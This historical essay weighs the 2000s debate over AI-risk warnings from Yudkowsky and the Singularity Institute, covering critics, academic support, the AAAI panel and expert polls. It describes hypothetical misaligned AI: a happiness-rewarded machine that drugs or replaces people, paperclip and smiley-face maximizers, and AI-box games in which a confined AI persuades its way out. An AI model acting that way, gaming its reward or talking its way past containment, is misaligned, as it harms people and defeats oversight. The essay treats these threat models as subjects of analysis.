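The same message contained Yudkowsky's best technical objection. He wrote that a machine rewarded for human happiness, as Hibbard proposed, could satisfy its goal by drugging people or replacing them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would appear to work until the machine was strong enough to do one of these things. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what happiness involves, as a baby's love of warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said he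 loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Neither man changed his mind about regulation or rewards. But in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (December 2005), Hibbard acknowledged that the institute's newer theory no longer relied on the undefined terms, though he thought it still neglected politics. The institute had therefore changed its position on one of his four points, though his criticism may not have been the reason.

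### The smiley faces, again

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated his draft chapter, which included an example of a machine filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused a general framework with one algorithm. He also complained that the example contradicted itself, because the machine had to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He thought Yudkowsky preferred "drama over reason".

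Yudkowsky answered that the machine would not be making a mistake by its own standards, because its training would have given it a goal that smiley faces satisfied and no other goal by which to judge that one. This is a good reply, and it applies to more than neural networks. A clever machine might know exactly what its designers meant and still have no reason to care. The reply showed that intelligence would not correct a wrong goal, but not that Hibbard's design would learn one.

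He also treated Hibbard fairly. He explained that the book's editors wanted him to quote named people, and that he had picked Hibbard because Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal, while others had proposed similar things only in conversation or email. He promised a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply however the rest of their dispute went, and a published version of his argument has one. He admitted that he could not justly stop anyone from quoting *Creating Friendly AI* in the same way, since it was "a legitimate example of what not to do". At the time, it was only five years old and was the institute's most substantial work on the subject.

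He did not withdraw the criticism, and he repeated it in a later post, *Magical Categories*, which quotes both Hibbard's proposal and his reply.

Hibbard eventually gave up the design. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that such an AI would get more reward by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited this point to other researchers, and still thought the smiley-face claim was wrong, though now moot. But the error he admitted is close to Yudkowsky's 2003 objection that the machine would drug people. Hibbard writes in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his own work, that later in 2012 the institute gave one of his papers a prize and made him a research associate.

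An observer at the end of 2009 would have seen only a stalemate. Hibbard's later concession suggests that Yudkowsky had the stronger technical argument, but Yudkowsky never really answered Hibbard on politics.

### Horgan and other video debates

John Horgan's 2008 interview for Bloggingheads.tv, a video discussion site, is much weaker evidence, because Horgan expected a follower of Kurzweil and prepared for the wrong opponent. The account of what went wrong is also his own, written eight years later.

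Horgan's more serious charge was that the Singularity was an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracted people from problems like war and climate change. When he put this to Yudkowsky in the 2016 Scientific American interview, Yudkowsky answered that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe them. Whatever the believers' motives, the forecast depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose a first gain of 1 unit leads to a second gain of *k* units, the second to a third of *k*², and so on. If *k* stays at 0.5, the gains never total more than 2 units, but if it stays at 1.5, each gain is larger than the last and the tenth alone is about 38 units.

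This is a good answer to the charge as Horgan put it, though it came too late for an observer in the 2000s. Motives still matter, because someone who cannot estimate *k* has to rely partly on other people's judgment, and wishful thinking is a reason to trust that judgment less.

Yudkowsky went on debating sceptics on the same site. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was happy to take part because he thought the questions were important. He mainly doubted that machines would start rapidly improving themselves in the "not-too-distant" future. In 2010 Yudkowsky debated the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, and MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced a full transcript that volunteers had made. Yudkowsky was probably not trying to avoid hard questions, since he accepted these invitations and MIRI publicized a transcript afterwards.

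Yudkowsky had less to say about whether his own group could succeed. In the comments on his September 2008 post about his past folly, Shane Legg pointed out that the institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder problem than its rivals with fewer permitted methods. Yudkowsky replied that a researcher could not see what the problem required until he stopped thinking about rivals and time pressure. He added that if Legg was right that somebody else would get there first, "we're all doomed". This explains why he would not hurry, but it gives no reason to expect the institute to get there first.

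### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

The next important critic was Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. The institute helped fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he held the title of director of research while the funding lasted. He was still an adviser to the institute when he published his objections on 29 October 2010.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, accepted that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The idea he rejected was that it very probably would unless somebody first found a design they could prove safe. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and said he had not found a clear logical argument for this anywhere, so he put one together himself:

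1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose them.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself suddenly, and people could do little to stop it.
4. If that AI did not start from a provably safe design, it would probably not respect people's right to exist.

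Ben Goertzel found the first step of the institute's argument plausible and doubted the rest. Human values had changed throughout history and seemed robust to him. He did not expect a sudden takeoff until an AI had obviously become as intelligent as a very clever person, and he thought progress to that point would be fairly gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical system safe. He thought "friendliness" was too vague to express in mathematics, and that any proof about a real machine would depend on physics that scientists might later revise. He preferred to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and study them to learn about AI ethics.

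Goertzel was right that the case was badly presented, since readers had to assemble it from Yudkowsky's chapter, Omohundro's paper and many blog posts. But Goertzel's version was weaker than the one those texts supported, because it mentioned only in passing why a machine indifferent to people would harm them, although Omohundro had explained this.

Goertzel wrote the essay because the institute's sympathisers had swamped an earlier post of his with hostile comments. One told him that going ahead without being certain of safety was "committing the Holocaust", though Goertzel doubted that this person was directly affiliated with the institute. The discussion on LessWrong, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), was better. One member argued that a clever AI would keep people alive because it could gain from cooperating with them for a very long time. Others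 replied that this holds only if the AI cannot turn people into something more useful. Another member advised the sceptic to read Yudkowsky's posts to see how much higher LessWrong's standards of reasoning were than almost anyone else's.

Three days after Goertzel's essay, a member posted a list of things he wanted the institute to publish. More than fourteen months later, Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, began a written dialogue with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) starts with the points on which they agreed. Muehlhauser began a similar exchange with Hibbard that April, published as *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2012).

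### GiveWell's assessment

The fullest outside assessment came from Karnofsky at GiveWell, which had received several requests for its opinion of the institute. In *Singularity Summit*, a short blog post from June 2010, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good use of donations. In the comments he said he could not set a minimum for its chance of success, and that giving money on that basis would be a mistake however high the stakes. He also thought most people who rejected such causes were too dismissive. In January 2012 he said he still held all these views about AI and the institute.

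Karnofsky's long review later that year was much harsher. His best-known objection was that the institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. He also thought that even a supposedly Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He would have put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof of its safety. He quoted a LessWrong member, Wei Dai, who had compared the problem to cryptography, where experts had written security proofs for decades and still sometimes found that a proof was wrong or had proved the wrong thing. Karnofsky thought this comment understated the risks. He concluded that the institute's work would probably have no effect, and that any effect it had would increase the danger.

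Much of this supports the goals claim, although Karnofsky did not put it that way. He agreed that a very powerful AI agent would probably be disastrous, and he was more pessimistic than the institute about whether anyone could prevent the disaster. He was mainly attacking the institute claim.

Karnofsky criticized the organization just as severely. He had read a very large part of the institute's writing and found no clear response to any of his three main objections. He thought that claims with such enormous implications should have attracted more impressive endorsements. He knew of no public statement in which Peter Thiel or Ray Kurzweil, the institute's best-known supporters, agreed with its specific views, and their talks gave him the impression that they disagreed. The institute had also passed up chances to test itself, for example by producing a harmless but commercially useful invention.

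He was most troubled by the belief of the institute's people, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's posts on rationality and disagreed with little in them, but pointed out that writing good essays about basketball doesn't show that someone can play. He thought this belief made the institute too quick to blame critics' reasoning when its arguments didn't persuade them, and too slow to re-examine those arguments. Its supporters showed the same habit, on a small scale, in the advice given to the sceptic on LessWrong in 2010.

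The review also mentioned a 2009 theft of $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget for that year. Karnofsky regarded the theft as a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had not found a satisfactory public explanation. It is a reason to doubt that the institute could manage a project on which human survival depended, though it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

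Muehlhauser's comment on the draft covered much more than the tool objection. He generally agreed that the complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or incorrect but not clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the institute's favour. By September, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had published longer replies, and Karnofsky responded to them in the comments. Readers on LessWrong, where Karnofsky had posted his review, received it respectfully. One member, who opened a separate thread for his first objection, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, called the critique "excellent".

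### What would a crank have done?

A crank of the kind Gardner described would have ignored these critics, insulted them or blamed a conspiracy. Yudkowsky was sometimes rude, especially about politicians, but he answered Hibbard within hours and told readers where to find Hibbard's side. He also disowned his own early theory. The institute gave the title of director of research to Goertzel, who rejected its central argument. Goertzel praised the institute for inviting people who strongly disagreed with it to speak at its Singularity Summits.

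Muehlhauser's concession was even stronger evidence. If 30% of sound organizations would publicly agree with much of a hostile review, compared with 5% of organizations run by cranks, the concession would multiply the odds that the institute was sound by six. But an observer at the end of 2009 could not have used this evidence, and it shows more about Muehlhauser, who was new to the job, than about the people in charge before him.

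The institute's publishing habits count against it. It published most of its arguments on its own websites, where most readers were sympathetic, and Karnofsky thought it published little for the size of its staff. Yudkowsky could quote Hibbard's work from a peer-reviewed journal, while the institute's guidelines that Hibbard criticized were available only on its website. Peer reviewers might have been wrong about superintelligence, but they would have asked for definitions and probably for a single clear statement of the argument, which Goertzel could not find.

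The scores below cover the exchanges described above, up to the end of 2009. A 0 means the authors sought out the best objections, answered them clearly and changed their claims when they lost the argument. A 3 means they ignored or abused their critics.

| Claim | End of 2009 | Main reason | Did the 2012 review support the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | Open debate with sceptics, mostly about timing | Hardly tested, since Karnofsky concentrated on other claims |
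| Speed | 2 | Used to dismiss regulation, with little defence in those replies | Yes, Karnofsky found the case for a sudden jump missing |
| Goals | 1 | Prompt, detailed replies and a disowned early theory | No, the score was too kind, because the tool objection had no clear answer |
| Institute | 2 | No good reply to Legg about why this group would succeed | Yes, the director agreed about past competence |

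A thorough observer could have given the goals claim a 2 without waiting for Karnofsky. Karnofsky noticed that Legg and another commenter, Denis Bider, had suggested something like a tool AI in the comments on Yudkowsky's August 2008 post about machines that only answer questions. The discussion ended without settling the point, as anyone reading the comments in 2009 could have seen.

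## How much should academic support and academic doubt have counted?

Most of the Singularity Institute's arguments with its critics took place on mailing lists and blogs, which anyone could join. A careful observer who could not settle the technical points alone might reasonably have asked what academics thought, but for most of the decade hardly any had published a view. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wrote that academics had largely failed to appreciate Good's article, and that later discussion had mostly happened on internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops. The academic exceptions he named were Bostrom, Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

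Academics' silence was only weak evidence against the warnings, because academics could not have rejected arguments they had not read. But it made each published endorsement or rejection stand out, so an observer could easily give any one of them too much weight.

### Bostrom's papers and his Oxford institute

In the early 2000s, academic support for AI risk arguments came mostly from Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) listed ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential. He ranked the sudden ones roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. It came after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, but ahead of engineered diseases and asteroids. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm claim.

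Bostrom's entry on superintelligence is four sentences long. It retells the story of the machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator, which Yudkowsky had discussed in *Creating Friendly AI*. The only source Bostrom gave for further analysis was an early version of that document. So the paper brought the goals claim into an academic journal without adding an argument for it.

Oxford's library record lists Bostrom's *Existential risks* as peer reviewed and published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. According to Edge's short biography, *Nick Bostrom*, he co-founded both that institute and the World Transhumanist Association. The journal's reviewers were therefore probably more willing than most to take the subject seriously.

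Bostrom (2003) went further in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years". His reason was that reaching human level looked much harder than going on from there, but he did not explain why it looked harder. He also imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which turned the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He argued that a machine would keep such a goal, since changing it would make paperclips less likely, but he limited this argument to machines with one clearly identified top goal, which he thought people might not have.

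A careful reader would have noticed two weakly supported claims. Bostrom wrote that a general superintelligence might be better thought of as an agent than as a "mere tool", but he gave only two sentences to this assumption, which Karnofsky attacked nine years later. Bostrom also claimed "preliminary experimental evidence" that a machine locked in a computer could talk its way out, but this evidence was Yudkowsky's AI-box games, whose transcripts were unpublished.

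Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it might protect them from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had argued in his 2000 plan for building it before nanotechnology arrived, though he did not yet see much need for care. Bostrom's six-page paper appeared again in a journal in 2006 and in an anthology on science fiction and philosophy in 2009, so an observer who counted publications would have counted one argument three times.

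Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his *Curriculum Vitae* records that he directed it until it closed in 2024. The cranks Gardner described rarely get to found an institute at a leading university. Oxford had judged Bostrom worth employing and his questions worth studying, which counts against dismissing the subject. But his Oxford colleagues didn't have to accept his answers, and the institute's existence doesn't show that they did.

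### A book, a conference paper and a thesis

Three more pieces of support appeared in 2008. The most visible was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press and edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, according to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*. It included two chapters by Yudkowsky, one of them on AI. A university press would normally check that such a book was competent as a whole, but the editors choose the contributors, so publication by the press was weaker evidence for the quality of the AI chapter than for that of the volume.

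Omohundro's paper on the drives of advanced AIs came out of the Memphis conference that March. The conference was the first in a series on artificial general intelligence, so it attracted people who already thought such machines possible. Goertzel co-edited the proceedings while he was the Singularity Institute's director of research, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* listing. His 2010 essay made plain that he did not share the institute's fears, so he is unlikely to have accepted the paper simply because he agreed with it.

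Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), passed a more demanding test when a committee of five professors accepted it in June 2008. Legg wrote it at a Swiss AI institute with money from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Its subject was AIXI, an imaginary agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined in the late 1990s. Hutter had proved that AIXI would learn to behave optimally in every environment where a general agent can do so, but it needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg used the theory to define a formal measure of intelligence, which scores any agent by how well it does across a vast range of environments. He also proved limits on how powerful a very general agent can be if it runs on a real computer.

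The definition in Legg's thesis gave "more intelligent than a person" a fairly exact meaning, which the warnings had mostly lacked. It supported the claim that superintelligence was possible only a little, because defining superintelligence doesn't bring anyone closer to building it. The thesis's last chapter, which Legg noted he had not published any of before, discusses whether superintelligent machines are possible and whether building them is a good idea. Examiners who pass a thesis for its theorems are not endorsing its closing discussion, so an observer should have given the committee's approval little weight on the question of danger.

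### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers's paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, too late for an observer at the end of 2009. But he had begun it because the institute invited him to its 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, so some of the public could already have heard him discuss the subject. He set out the reasoning more carefully than the institute had.

He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" was a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then ran:

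1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" meant within centuries, and "soon after" meant within decades. Each step also held only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

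Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight ought to produce it faster. He measured intelligence only by behaviour, so his arguments did not depend on whether a simulated brain would really understand anything, which some philosophers deny. He reasoned that a machine that merely acted superintelligent would change the world just as much.

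The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method once they have it. But simulating a brain more accurately only gives a better copy of the same mind. Chalmers thought the copies would still speed up the search for a method that could be improved.

For the third premise, Chalmers needed what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the newest is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they add up to only about 21%, and there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.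 He answered that small differences in intelligence among people already produce large differences in what they can design, citing Alan Turing, who helped design the computer. The example is suggestive, but Turing also had colleagues, money and a century of earlier mathematics to build on.

The premises support the possibility claim best. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". The argument supports the speed claim much less. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps but defended only "within decades", and none of the premises implies that a single project would pull ahead of the rest of the world.

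None of the premises is about goals. Chalmers discussed them separately and expected disaster, by human standards, from any powerful AI+ with the wrong values, including one that was merely indifferent to human survival. He leaned towards thinking that intelligence does not determine values, but he gave no estimate of how often designers would get the values wrong. His position is close to the conditional version of the goals claim. On the institute claim, he called provably friendly AI an ideal to aim at, but thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to be built that way.

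The journal then invited replies, and Chalmers (2012) answered 26 of them in *The singularity*. One was *Can intelligence explode?* by Hutter (2012), Legg's supervisor, which treated the original article as the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject and asked whether intelligence has an upper bound. Hanson and Goertzel also contributed. The number of replies shows that academics would discuss the subject once a respected philosopher had raised it, but it is poor evidence of agreement because the editors had asked for the commentaries.

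### How independent was the support?

Bostrom had been on the Extropians list with Yudkowsky in the 1990s. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, credited him with bringing order to ideas that might never have survived outside the "half-crazy" corner of the internet where they formed. By early 2008 he was an adviser to the Singularity Institute, and *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blogger's copy of an encyclopedia article, still listed him on its board of advisers. Omohundro wrote on his own website, in *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), that he sat on the same board.

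| Support | Claims it bore on | Tie to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's papers, 2002 and 2003 | Speed, goals | Cited Yudkowsky's web documents; later an adviser |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | Goals | Yudkowsky wrote the AI chapter and an adviser co-edited the book |
| Omohundro's paper, 2008 | Goals | Adviser since 2007 or earlier |
| Legg's thesis, 2008 | Possibility | Won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute afterwards |
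| Chalmers's paper, 2010 | Possibility, a little for speed and goals | Spoke at the institute's summit; thanked its president, Michael Vassar, for comments |

These ties affect how much an observer learns from each new name, though there is nothing improper about them. People who take an unusual subject seriously tend to find each other and end up on the same boards and in the same books.

Suppose an academic was 30% likely to endorse the goals claim if it was true and 20% likely if it was false. One endorsement would then multiply the odds of the claim by 1.5. If three academics endorsed it after each checking the reasons independently, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. An observer who started at 10% would end at about 27%.

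Suppose instead that the three know each other and have read the same documents. Once one has endorsed the claim, the other two are quite likely to follow whether or not it is true, say 66% likely if it is true and 60% if it is false. Each of those two endorsements then multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Together, the three multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.8, which takes an observer who started at 10% to about 17%. The figures are invented, but they show why endorsements from a group of friends should count for less than endorsements from the same number of strangers. The chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* is the least independent endorsement, because Yudkowsky wrote it himself, though it appeared alongside work by more established scholars.

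Support from linked sources still has some value. Bostrom had argued for early superintelligence in 1998, before the institute existed, and an academic risks some reputation by writing about machines that kill people to make paperclips. Omohundro had reached the claim about goals by an argument Yudkowsky had not used. These are reasons to set the extra factor at 1.1 rather than 1.

Endorsements from outside the circle were scarce, as Karnofsky later complained. Hofstadter organized symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000, and the announcement *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) quotes him saying that the idea seems wild but raises vital questions. This showed interest rather than agreement, and Chalmers cites him as a sceptic about timelines of decades. Russell and Norvig's textbook of December 2009 probably counts for more, since it taught the field's own students about Friendly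 AI, though citing a worry in a textbook does not mean endorsing it.

### The AAAI panel

The best evidence on the other side came from the AAAI. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including both chairs and some of the best-known people in the field, such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. After months of email and telephone calls, 19 of the participants met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975.

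In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group working on these questions suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

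Horvitz and Selman did not explain why. The closest they came was a comparison with 1975, when biologists had suddenly gained the power to alter genes. AI, they wrote, had made "relatively graceful" progress, which its own researchers called somewhat disappointing. This is a sensible reason to doubt that superhuman machines were near, but it has almost no bearing on what such a machine would do, and not much on whether progress would stay graceful once machines did the research. Both chairs also called the document interim, and no later version had replaced it when Springer reprinted it three years later.

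Some panelists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, which they expected to clarify how likely each form was. An observer could fairly wonder how the panel had judged something unlikely before defining it clearly. The panel had reviewed earlier writings on the idea, but the only futurist the chairs named was Kurzweil, as an example of utopian hopes. They traced fears of losing control to novels and films, and mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute took part. So it is unclear whether the panel was rejecting the Singularity Institute's argument or the scenarios in novels and films.

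The panelists' expertise was very relevant to the possibility claim. They had spent decades learning how hard it is to make a machine see, plan or learn, and Yudkowsky had not built anything comparable. Their experience helped somewhat with the speed claim, because they knew how rarely one good idea had advanced a whole field. It helped least with the goals claim, because nobody had built a machine of the kind in dispute, and working out a goal's consequences took decision theory and philosophy as much as programming. Some of the panelists knew decision theory well, so they could have judged Omohundro's paper if they had read it.

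An observer also had to be as careful about the independence of the panel's doubts as about that of the institute's friends. The 25 panelists came from several countries and many universities, but they had discussed the question together, and two people wrote up the result without a vote, so it was one report from one profession. The profession also had its own reasons to reassure the public, since the same paragraph of the report recommended teaching outsiders about AI's promise.

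The panel did raise some concerns. It agreed that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimize unexpected outcomes. Such research differs from work on Friendly AI, but by supporting it the panel conceded that designers might not know what their machines would do. Another group warned about malicious software that could learn about people over long periods and act in secret.

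When Springer reprinted the report as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), the machine learning researcher Itamar Arel added a comment. He read the report as a reflection of the field's disappointment, and warned that dismissing human-level machines might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He also cited deep learning, then still a niche field, as a promising sign.

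About five years after the panel, in slides for a talk titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field, and the panel had found them "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, but he gave no figures.

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. Researchers had long written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that another system would supply a description of the machine's surroundings. He cited Stanley, the driverless car of 2005, which he described as driving "blind". Thrun, who had built Stanley, was on the panel. Selman added that hardly anyone had foreseen the advance in perception, and that many researchers had abandoned the neural networks behind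 it.

On this account, the panel's doubts rested on slow progress and faded when progress sped up. Nothing on the slides suggests that anyone had refuted the goals claim in 2009 or proved it by 2014. An observer in 2009 couldn't have known that machine perception was about to improve, but could have worked out from the report's comparison with 1975 that the panel's comfort depended on progress staying slow.

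### What the polls found

Horvitz and Selman reported a general mood, but there are also figures from three polls taken between 2006 and 2011, each of whoever had come to a particular conference. In July 2006, the organizers of a Dartmouth meeting for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the roughly 120 people who answered, about 41% chose more than fifty years, another 41% chose never, and fewer than one in five expected it within fifty years.

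In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the next conference in the series where Omohundro had spoken. They asked when machines would pass for human in conversation (the Turing test), do schoolwork, produce Nobel-quality research and surpass the human level. Most expected human-level AI within a few decades. In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at a conference in Oxford, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

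These results conflict mostly because the audiences differed. People who attend a conference on general AI tend to think it is coming, while the Dartmouth audience had other reasons to attend. The Dartmouth question was also about a harder achievement, since a machine could outdo people at most intellectual work without simulating every aspect of their minds. Only the 2006 result was available before the end of 2009.

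Even that poll is weaker evidence against the possibility claim than it seems, because someone who chose "more than fifty years" could have meant 2070 or 2500. The share who expected success by 2100 could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 59%, and an observer could describe the claim as a minority view or as one that split respondents about evenly without contradicting the poll.

The Dartmouth question was about timing, but around 2011 a few researchers answered emailed questions that included the risk of extinction. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at zero, Tim Finin of the University of Maryland at one in a thousand, and Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories below 1%. Hayes argued that a machine would have no lust for power unless somebody designed it to. This missed Omohundro's argument, which doesn't require a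 lust for power, only a goal that more resources would serve. Several other researchers declined to answer, and some said the questions were outside their expertise. That may be the most informative result, because it suggests that many experts on building AI did not consider themselves experts on its long-term effects.

### A likelihood ratio for each side

The panel's scepticism should have lowered the odds of the speed claim most. Suppose that leading researchers were 95% likely to issue a sceptical report if the claim was false, and 60% likely to do so even if it was true, because the field had been disappointed for fifty years and the idea sounded like science fiction. An observer should then have multiplied the odds of the claim by 60/95, or about 0.6. That factor would have been much lower if the panel had published an argument that held up when checked.

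The ratios below are illustrative and apply to the end of 2009, so they leave out Chalmers's paper, the later polls and Selman's slides.

| Claim | Support | Doubt | Combined | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Legg's definitions against the Dartmouth poll and the field's slow pace |
| Speed | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | A sentence or two from Bostrom against the panel |
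| Goals | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | Linked endorsements with reasons against a panel that gave none |
| Institute | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Academics on its advisory board, but Legg doubted its strategy |

Only the speed claim changes much, and it becomes less credible. The goals claim becomes slightly more credible because Bostrom and Omohundro published reasoning that an observer could examine, while the panel published a conclusion. A reader who trusted professional standing more than written reasons could reasonably use 0.5 instead of 0.7, which would make the combined figure 0.9.

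At the end of 2005, the only academic support available to the observer was Bostrom's two papers and his new Oxford institute. These might have justified a ratio of 1.5 for the goals claim. There was almost no organized doubt to weigh against them, but only because academics had neglected the subject, and an observer who took the lack of published opposition for agreement would have been badly misled.

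## Should failed transhumanist forecasts have counted against the AI warnings?

In the 2000s the public mostly encountered the idea of superhuman AI through films and Ray Kurzweil's best-sellers, rather than the Singularity Institute's papers. Anyone who looked for the warnings found them among people who also advocated cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Many of that group's other forecasts were failing by 2009, and a careful observer had to decide whether this was a reason to doubt the warnings too.

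### The company the warnings kept

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom had all written for the Extropians list. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, describes transhumanists as expecting gains in lifespan, intelligence and pleasure to speed one another up. Many Extropians were interested in cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Even during their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky both urged their readers to sign up to be frozen.

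Drexler's nanotechnology was supposed to revive people who had been frozen. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. He expected them to bring cheap goods and cures for disease, but also warned that they might reduce the living world to grey goo.

Kurzweil was much better known. He had invented a scanner that read text in any typeface aloud for blind people, and his books argued for a "law of accelerating returns". According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he accepted that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but thought a new one always takes over on a steeper curve, so overall progress never slows. He traced this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. He also bet $20,000 that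 a computer would pass for human by 2029.

The AAAI panel's discussion shows how outsiders conflated the AI warnings with transhumanist forecasts. Some panelists thought the public had begun to see the matter as urgent, and Horvitz and Selman cited as an example Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the film that was to follow. They grouped hopes of utopia and fears of catastrophe as "radical" views that frighten people because both involve losing control of the machines. They compared existing research on controlling robots to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. An observer who relied on the panel would have taken the warnings for a pessimistic version of Kurzweil's forecasts, much as Horgan took Yudkowsky for Kurzweil's follower.

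### How the forecasts were turning out

Drexler's forecasting record was hard to judge in the 2000s. Nobody had built a molecular assembler, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued publicly that nobody could. But the date Yudkowsky attributed to Drexler, 2013, had not yet passed. Cryonics had not revived anyone, but its supporters had not promised a revival by any particular year.

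Kurzweil put dates on his forecasts, and some of them came true. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he wrote in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and in 1999 that military drones would be commonplace by 2009. He also foresaw in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach libraries and databases around the world. The journalist John Rennie pointed out in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that this last forecast was less original than it sounds. France had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers, shop and flirt.

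In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009, and many of them looked bad as the year approached. He expected people to wear at least a dozen computers networked together. Schoolchildren would talk to computers weighing less than a pound and be taught by software, and cars would drive themselves on intelligent highways.

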